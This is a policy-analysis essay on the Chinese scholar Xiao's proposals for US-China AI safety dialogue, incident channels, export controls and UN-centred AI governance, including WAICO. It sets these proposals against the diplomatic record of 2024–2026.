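Xiao's categories come from the *International AI Safety Report*, which the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio chairs. According to China Daily, the report drew on more than 100 experts nominated or supported by over 30 countries and international organisations, including China. Its first category is "malicious use", and it discusses attackers linked to states as well as criminals. It also treats loss of control as a kind of malfunction. Xiao's August article refers only to the vaguer "unexpected frontier model behavior", even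 though loss of control had been on the agenda of the unofficial talks for some time.

### Why the Geneva meeting failed

The United States and China came to their official meeting in Geneva in May 2024 with mismatched expectations, which spoiled the meeting and were reflected in the delegations they sent. MacCarthy and Schonander write that the American team consisted of technical experts led by Tarun Chhabra of the White House and Seth Center of the State Department, while China sent political and foreign policy officials. According to the Carnegie Endowment (2026), the Americans wanted to discuss extreme risks in detail, and the Chinese wanted the United States to lift its export controls.

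Geopolitechs' *China Announces New U.S.-China AI Dialogue After Trump Visit* suggests a deeper reason. Beijing seemed to see the dialogue as one way to steady the whole relationship, much like earlier climate talks, while Washington saw it as a specialised channel for managing risk. Chinese ministries with technical knowledge took part, but in a supporting role.

The regular working group Xiao proposes would help with the mismatch in personnel, but it would not settle the purpose of the talks, which became less clear in 2026. Chen (2026), in *US, China gear up for mid-September AI safety dialogue*, reported plans for the first official talks devoted exclusively to AI since Trump returned to office, with Bessent leading the American side. But when Bessent met Vice Premier He Lifeng in New York on 20 September, AI shared the agenda with tariffs and critical minerals, according to Al Jazeera's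 *US, China open high-level talks ahead of Trump-Xi summit* (2026). China Daily's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026) also describes the AI exchanges as part of economic and trade consultations. It helps that senior economic officials can get their leaders' attention, but they are also used to trading one concession for another.

### Chips, sanctions and the price of talking

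Many American analysts want to rule out a "chips for safety" trade, in which Washington would relax its controls on advanced AI chips and Beijing would promise stronger safety measures. The Carnegie Endowment recommends rejecting such a deal, as Washington did in 2024. MacCarthy and Schonander would keep export controls out of the talks altogether, as would Chris McGuire, a former Biden administration official who wants tighter controls.

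They reason that sensible safety measures should not need a reward. When Biden and Xi endorsed human control over nuclear weapons, neither made his country's restraint conditional on the other's. Each thought the policy was in his country's interest and said so. Chips given in exchange for a safety promise would also be hard to take back. China could abandon the promise after a year and keep the computing power, and outsiders might not notice.

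Xiao does not propose such a deal, but she does ask governments to avoid new sanctions or technology restrictions "immediately preceding a dialogue". The wording applies to both countries, but in practice it would restrain Washington more because the US relies more on these tools in AI.

The burden on Washington depends on how often the two sides meet. Trump and Xi held three summits in 2026, in May, September and November. If the dialogue met as often and "immediately" meant six weeks, Washington would have to hold back new measures for about eighteen weeks, or a third of the year. Chinese companies could use each pause to stockpile chips, and Beijing could prolong a pause by postponing a meeting. But delaying measures would concede much less than repealing them, and the talks have some value to Washington. *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests* (Chow, 2026) cites former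 US officials who expect the talks to offer insight into China's advances and vulnerabilities.

Washington did not follow her advice. It tightened its limits on exports of advanced AI chips just before the November summit, according to BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026), but the summit went ahead. It is much harder to tell from outside whether the restrictions stop experts from speaking frankly, which is closer to Xiao's concern.

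### Would anyone answer?

The record of earlier crisis lines is probably the most serious problem for her contact points. Freeman and McFarland (2026), in *Seatbelts for Speeders*, list a presidential telephone link agreed in 1998, a defence link in 2008 and a hotline on cybercrime in 2016. In a crisis, Beijing has rarely used them:

| Year | Crisis | Response from Beijing |
|---|---|---|
| 1999 | US bombing of the Chinese embassy in Belgrade | Jiang Zemin refused President Clinton's call for several days |
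| 2001 | Collision of a US spy plane and a Chinese fighter | The foreign ministry took 12 hours to answer the US ambassador |
| 2022 | House Speaker Nancy Pelosi's visit to Taiwan | US defence leaders could not reach their counterparts |
| 2023 | US shooting down of a Chinese balloon | The defence minister refused a call on the defence link |

Freeman and McFarland give several reasons. Chinese leaders suspect that hotlines, like "seatbelts for speeders", encourage the United States to take risks near China. Some Chinese strategists see a crisis as a chance to show resolve and gain leverage. And junior officials don't dare talk to a foreign government until the leadership has settled its position, which can take days.

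The exception was in autumn 2020, when China feared that Trump might start a military crisis before the election and General Mark Milley used the defence link to reassure his Chinese counterpart. Beijing welcomed the call because it wanted to know what the Americans intended.

This suggests that an AI channel would work better when an American system malfunctioned than when a Chinese one did. Chinese officials might well want to hear that an alarming American malfunction was an accident, but after a Chinese malfunction, somebody in Beijing would have to admit a failure before the leadership had decided what to say. A reply that took days would be too late in a case like that of the satellite ground station, where there are only minutes to spare.

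Xiao does not discuss this record in the August article. A text-based line on which an official can acknowledge a message without replying to it might cope better, an idea that Freeman and McFarland credit to Christian Ruhl, an expert on global risks. A junior officer would find that much easier than handling a telephone call. Starting with routine notices, such as reports of software vulnerabilities, would also give both sides practice before a crisis. In September, Tianjiao Jiang went further than Xiao and proposed a dedicated military hotline for AI incidents, AsiaOne reported. It would reach the people who control weapons, but the military lines are the ones that Beijing has left unanswered.

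### What the governments agreed in 2026

In Beijing in May, Trump and Xi agreed to begin an intergovernmental dialogue on AI. Bessent spoke of a protocol on best practices to keep advanced models away from non-state actors. In September the two leaders agreed to hold the next session by November and to set up a channel for incidents. The White House said they had also agreed to use the term "super intelligence" in place of "artificial intelligence", according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026). The Chinese foreign ministry still used "AI" when it announced a "China-US AI Dialogue".

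Before the November summit in Shenzhen, Bessent expected the two sides to share methods for testing advanced models, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). The table compares Xiao's requests with the results.

| Xiao's request | What the governments announced | What remains open |
|---|---|---|
| Regular technical exchange on testing | A dialogue; Bessent expected an exchange of testing methods | Who takes part and how often |
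| Emergency contact points | A channel for serious AI incidents | Who staffs it, what triggers an alert, what follows |
| Action against misuse | General support for preventing it | Protected infrastructure and negative lists |
| Cooperation on children, jobs and education | Nothing specific | Everything |
| No new restrictions just before talks | Nothing; Washington tightened chip controls | Whether either side would accept such a pause |

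The incident channel is the closest match. Xiao's article appeared less than four weeks before the September summit, but the timing is poor evidence of her influence because she had called for better communication about major incidents in May, as had other experts. The channel also lacks details it needs to be usable. In mid-November, EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) noted that public statements did not explain who would staff it or what would happen after an alert. Two of Xiao's colleagues at CISS had raised the same issue in September in China Daily's *Experts see scope for China-US cooperation on AI risks* (2026). Sun Chenghao wants the governments to name the responsible departments and the incidents that require notice, and Zhou Bo wants clear conditions for making contact. Xiao lists types of incident but sets no threshold.

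The leaders went beyond her August list on military AI, at least in words. Bessent said on 20 November that they had agreed in Shenzhen that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). This covers far more than the 2024 nuclear pledge, but "involved" is weaker than "control". Neither side has explained how the understanding will work, according to Udinmwen's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (2026).

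It is unclear whether the dialogue held its own session in November or the summit replaced it. Brookings scheduled an online discussion, *What is next for the US-China AI safety dialogue?* (2026), for 23 November, but there is no confirmation that Xiao spoke there. She does not seem to have published anything on the official talks since the *Foreign Policy* article, so her view of the Shenzhen understanding is unknown.

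### Does trust come before cooperation or after it?

Xiao has given different answers on whether the two countries need trust before they can cooperate. In her 2025 reply to Sisson, she wrote that rebuilding trust was the only way forward. In *Inflection Point in an Era of Distrust*, from March 2026, she explains where such a view might come from. Western security thinking, she writes, holds that rules and transparency can build trust gradually, while China's diplomatic culture more often treats trust as "a precondition for cooperation". She then departs from the Chinese approach she describes, arguing that AI spreads so fast and unpredictably that the two countries should cooperate on narrow technical matters even without trust, "not to establish trust, but to reduce the probability of miscalculation".

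*Beyond the AI Race* is closer to the Western view in expressing hope that small steps will create some trust. Although the August article has "Despite Mutual Distrust" in its title, it says meaningful progress will depend on "a minimum level of mutual confidence".

One can reconcile most of this, since officials may need a little confidence to start talking and may gain more as they go. But Xiao never says how much is enough, and a government that does not want to talk can always say there is too little. China's defence ministry did roughly that in 2023, when it explained the refused call by saying that the United States had "not created the proper atmosphere". An emergency channel has to work when the atmosphere is at its worst, so her March 2026 position suits it better than the one she took in August.

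## The United Nations, China's governance proposals and international forums

Xiao does not want Washington and Beijing to write the rules for AI by themselves. Since 2025 she has also asked them to work through the United Nations and to help developing countries build up their own AI. Her main recent essay on the subject is a commentary for CGTN, a Chinese state broadcaster. She wrote it after meetings in Geneva in early July 2026, shortly before China's annual World AI Conference opened in Shanghai.

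### What Xiao thinks is fragmented

In *China's vision for global AI governance*, Xiao (2026) recalls a recurring worry in Geneva that AI is developing faster while its governance is becoming more fragmented.

Xiao begins with the "AI divide", a finding she takes from the UN's Independent International Scientific Panel on AI. In her reading of the panel's report, the divide is increasingly about who can shape the technology, not just who has access to it. A country may have millions of chatbot users and still have no influence over how the chatbots work. She fears that developing countries will find it harder to take part in the next wave of change, and that AI will then add to global inequality.

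Barriers to data and computing make this worse. Xiao lists rules that require companies to keep data inside a country, export controls on advanced chips, and limits on access to computing infrastructure. She accepts that every country has legitimate security concerns but thinks too much separation will raise costs and slow innovation.

Each country is writing its own AI rules to suit its politics, laws and economy. Xiao calls this understandable but wants the rules to be compatible. Otherwise, a company might have to test the same model several times against contradictory standards.

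Xiao uses the UN mostly to describe the problem. When she turns to solutions, she discusses China's initiatives and the Shanghai conference, and proposes no new task for the UN or its panel. Of the panel's findings, she picks the one closest to China's diplomatic priorities. ICT4Peace (2026), a Swiss foundation, puts more weight on what the panel calls the "evidence dilemma": by the time anyone has proved a harm, it may be too late to act. That finding would support Xiao's warnings about accidents, but she doesn't choose it.

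### The authoritative body she used to ask for

Her earlier proposals were more ambitious. *Can U.S. and China Rebuild Trust on AI?* (Xiao, 2025) responds to New York Times columnist Thomas Friedman, who had compared US–China cooperation on AI to nuclear arms control between Washington and Moscow. Xiao compares dictionary definitions of trust and reduces them to credibility, predictability and reliability. She argues that suspicion between the governments has destroyed credibility and that Trump's early foreign policy has made predictability scarce. AI itself is unreliable because it still produces false outputs that nobody can fully explain.

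One of her proposed remedies is for the two countries to explore, within the UN framework, "an authoritative organization to regulate behavior and protect actors". She repeated the idea in her November 2025 reply to Sisson, but called it an "authoritative international mechanism", which could be something looser than an organisation.

The wording closely follows her summary of the security dilemma, which begins with a world "lacking authoritative institutions to regulate state behavior or ensure protection". This explains why she wanted a body with authority rather than another forum. But China and the United States each have a veto in the Security Council, the UN body that can impose sanctions, so the new institution would need the consent of the two states it most needed to restrain. Xiao does not say what powers the institution would have or what would happen if either state refused to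 comply.

In 2026 Xiao asked for less. At the Shanghai Forum, an academic conference at Fudan University, she called for "a unified and coordinated governance architecture" but did not mention a UN authority (Xiao, 2026, *Framing AI as a Race Is Strategically Counterproductive for Global Risk Governance*). By July she wanted "greater interoperability" between national rules. *Beyond the AI Race*, published in August, mentions the UN's "central role", but as something that China has emphasised. Xiao does not explain the change. She may have concluded that the Trump administration would never accept a UN regulator, or she may have been writing to promote a conference.

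### The official proposals

Xiao cites two General Assembly resolutions from 2024 as a precedent for cooperation. The United States sponsored one in March and China the other in July. Transcend, a peace-studies network, says the American text promotes safe, secure and trustworthy AI for sustainable development, and the Chinese one promotes cooperation on capacity-building, meaning help with skills and infrastructure. In April 2025 Xiao called them "joint resolutions", but her November wording, that each country cosponsored resolutions, is more accurate. The resolutions show that the two governments can endorse compatible aims, but because neither text is binding, they don't show that either government would submit to an international authority.

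China has also made a series of proposals of its own:

- **Global AI Governance Initiative, October 2023.** Xi Jinping called for a balance between development and security and for an open, fair system of governance. Xiao treats this as the "normative foundation" for what followed.
- **AI Capacity-Building Action Plan, September 2024.** China presented this plan at a UN meeting. Jiang, in *Advancing global AI governance through joint endeavors*, lists its five principles, beginning with sovereign equality.
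- **Global AI Governance Action Plan, July 2025.** Premier Li Qiang announced thirteen points for international cooperation, according to the Carnegie Endowment. The text, which Digital Watch's *China's Action Plan for Global Governance of Artificial Intelligence* reproduces, presents the plan as a way to carry out commitments that UN members made in 2024.
- **AI+ International Cooperation Initiative, September 2025.** This promotes the use of AI in fields such as healthcare, farming and disaster prevention. Xiao thinks many developing countries need these uses more urgently than they need debates about the most advanced models.

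Li also proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization (WAICO) in July 2025, and 29 countries, including Russia, Brazil, Indonesia, Pakistan and Ethiopia, signed its founding agreement in Shanghai on 16 July 2026. WAICO is an independent intergovernmental organisation that follows the purposes of the UN Charter, according to the Chinese Foreign Ministry's *Signing Ceremony of the Agreement* (2026). But Caixin Global's *China Launches Shanghai-Based AI Governance Body With 29 Founding Nations* (2026) notes that it is outside the UN system.

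UN Secretary-General António Guterres attended the ceremony and called the organisation a "natural development" of Xi's 2023 initiative, according to Xinhua's *Mankind creates first global intergovernmental AI cooperation organization* (2026). The Next Web's *China's AI alliance keeps growing, just as Washington tells countries to choose* reported that nine more countries had joined within a month. The members had yet to settle its leadership and governance, according to SESEC's *After the World Data Organization, China Unveils WAICO for Global AI Cooperation*.

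In her July essay, Xiao mentions WAICO only as a proposal for discussion. In August, she cites it, along with China's promise of 5,000 training places for developing countries, as evidence that China sees AI as a "global public good" while others treat it as a strategic asset.

The training offer is small. China will spread the places over five years, so if it divided them equally among the 134 members of the Group of 77, the main bloc of developing countries at the UN, each would receive seven or eight a year. That might help a ministry understand AI, but it would not give a country the chips, electricity or engineers to build its own models. Those resources matter more if the divide is about the capacity to shape AI. The open models that Chinese companies release probably help more, since anyone with enough computing power can adapt them.

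WAICO also adds another institution to a system that Xiao considers too fragmented. The Chinese Foreign Ministry hopes for "mutual reinforcement" between WAICO and the UN's Global Dialogue on AI Governance, a forum for all member states. Xiao does not discuss how the two would divide the work.

### How far she follows Beijing

Most of the July essay restates China's position. Xiao writes that governance must not become a tool of "technological containment", and Xi, speaking in Shanghai that month, objected to "overstretching the national security concept" in AI. Both are referring chiefly to American export controls. Xiao's institute, I-AIIG, has a similar outlook. China Daily lists among the institute's main publications a draft report on global AI governance and "the Chinese Approach", and a work on the development and governance of frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose systems.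 Tsinghua has held an annual International Forum on AI Cooperation and Governance since 2020.

Her proposal for a UN authority was her clearest addition to the official line, because Beijing's plans stress sovereignty and consensus, which are hard to combine with a body that regulates states. Her complaint about data rules also went beyond that line, because China's cybersecurity law requires operators of critical infrastructure to store personal and other important data inside the country. She did not mention that law, so readers may take the complaint as criticism of other governments.

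The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American group that campaigns for international limits on advanced AI, quotes Xiao in *Promising Signals on AI Governance from China* (2026). The quotation comes from an April 2025 essay in which she called for the United States and China to address "the existential risks of AI". MIRI quotes her fairly, but the essay proposes no specific measures against these risks and is mostly about diplomatic trust.

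Critics of Beijing would reject her division of the world into countries that share AI and countries that hoard it. *Keep an eye on China's AI governance offensive*, an Australian commentary in The Strategist, calls China's campaign largely self-serving. It quotes Henry Gao, a law professor in Singapore, who says that China wants access to foreign models, talent and chips "because that is what it needs at this stage". It also notes that China restricts access to its own rare earths, and warns that the norms China exports will ignore human rights.

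Self-interest alone is a weak objection, since a poor country can benefit from an open model regardless of why it was released. The worry about rights is more serious, because Xiao calls for fairness, inclusiveness and respect for different development paths but does not say what should happen when a government uses AI to repress its own citizens.

### Would an intergovernmental body work?

In the Brookings podcast from Geneva, Edelman, from the American team in the unofficial talks, said he had heard people at the UN conference there ask for an AI equivalent of the International Atomic Energy Agency. He saw the appeal, particularly for countries that feel they receive rules but never write them. But he explained that "intergovernmental" generally means companies and civil-society groups are not invited. That would exclude much of the expertise that, as Xiao herself wrote in August, governments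 lack.

Xiao offered a partial answer at the Shanghai Forum, where she proposed platforms that connect governments, industry, academia and international organisations, along with specialised arrangements for particular fields. Her list omits civil society, although in July she praised the Shanghai conference for including it. However, a conference can invite anyone, including groups that cannot sign a treaty because they are not states. The UN's practice may also be changing. Brookings' *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* describes a new AI for Good Global Commission that pairs chief executives with heads of state. The commission gives companies a voice but does little for groups that want to restrain them.

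Edelman also expects that if national governments struggle to keep up with AI, international organisations will struggle more. UN members, for example, agreed to create the scientific panel in September 2024 and waited almost two years for its first report. WAICO went from a speech to a signed agreement in only a year, but China could move quickly because it needed only willing partners. A body meant to bind the United States could not be set up that way. Xiao does not answer this objection directly, though her specialised arrangements might move faster than a single large institution.

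In *U.S.-China AI Cooperation Under Trump 2.0*, Werbach (2025) expects Washington's hostility to global governance to increase China's influence in international organisations, but warns that the organisations may lose influence. Without American participation, the UN could have little control over the American companies that build many of the leading models, even if China wins the argument for a larger UN role.

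### A rival bloc?

Some in Washington treat WAICO as a competing camp. According to Al Manassa, an Egyptian news site citing Reuters, the State Department drafted a letter warning 35 countries that joining WAICO could affect their place in Pax Silica, an American-led technology partnership. The letter had not been sent at the time of the report. IAPP's *China promotes AI sovereignty and open models* suggests that WAICO is a response to Pax Silica, which aims to secure supplies of chips and critical minerals. But Li proposed WAICO in July 2025, five months before the United States launched Pax Silica, so Pax Silica is unlikely to have prompted the proposal, though it may have given Beijing a reason to hurry.

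European analysts disagree about WAICO's purpose. One contributor to CEIAS's *China's World AI Cooperation Organization and the Future of AI Governance* sees WAICO as an attempt to normalise an alternative to rights-based governance, and Serbia's membership as a warning to Europe. Another thinks it is a mistake to start from norms, because Chinese officials speak more about development and closing the AI divide. If the second view is right, WAICO is less of a threat to Washington, but it cannot become the authoritative regulator that Xiao wanted in 2025.

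Xiao would probably reply that Washington is the one forcing countries to choose. In February 2025 she told China Daily that Chinese companies had lost business in Southeast Asia after Washington put them on its export blacklist, and that America did not want China to work closely on AI with other countries, including those in Europe. The draft letter fits that complaint fairly well. But in August she contrasted two visions of AI and presented China's as the generous one, which also invites countries to choose.

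### Geneva and Munich

In June 2026 Xiao took some of the work of the unofficial US–China talks to the UN, where member states were holding informal consultations on military AI in Geneva. She gave a presentation in the session on basic terms and concepts. According to CISS (2026), she drew on official documents and positions to explain how China understands the main terms, so her presentation described Chinese policy rather than critiquing it.

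A few days later, at a conference run by the UN's disarmament research institute, UNIDIR, she presented the talks as a way for experts to reach a better understanding. UNIDIR's *Global Conference on AI, Security and Ethics 2026* (2026) lists the session, which she shared with Edelman and Tim Rutherford of the Minderoo Foundation, as "Building US-China norms for AI and national security". In 2024 Xiao and her co-author had hoped that the talks would contribute to international norms, and explaining contested terms to diplomats is a modest step towards that.

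Her essays on the Munich Security Conference, an annual meeting of political leaders and security experts, show where she expects China to find partners. In 2024 she saw intense discussion of AI there but little progress on regulating it. She was harsher about the organisers' annual report. According to China Policy's *PRC expert on the Munich Security Report 2024*, she compared it to a doctor who can diagnose an illness but not treat it, and blamed a "bloc mentality" that separates like-minded states from all others.

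A year later she was much milder. China Policy's *Munich Security Report 2025 less criticism than before* links the softer tone among Chinese experts to Beijing's efforts to improve relations with the European Union. In *Glimpses of 61st Munich Security Conference*, Xiao (2025) describes Europe's shock at a speech by Vice President JD Vance and sees fractures between the allies over security, trade and values. She also notes that international organisations and NGOs resent Washington's cuts to their funding, and calls these groups "potential allies" for China in global governance. This argument is more openly strategic than her essays on cooperation. It suggests that supporting the UN can help China compete with the United States as well as help manage AI risks.

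In *Munich in the Age of AI*, Xiao (2026) argues that European governments now want their own computing power and models because they depend heavily on American companies and no longer trust Washington to be predictable. She recalls that in 2024 the Biden administration used AI safety to bind Europe to the United States. In 2025 the British and American safety institutes changed their names, which she takes as a sign that concern had moved from technical hazards to national security.

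She reports these plans without criticism and insists that they do not mean decoupling from the United States. Yet they include local supply chains and a "European tech stack", which could easily produce the kind of fragmentation she complained about four months later. They may not favour China either, since the European Parliament report she cites calls for less dependence on all suppliers outside the EU, including Chinese ones.
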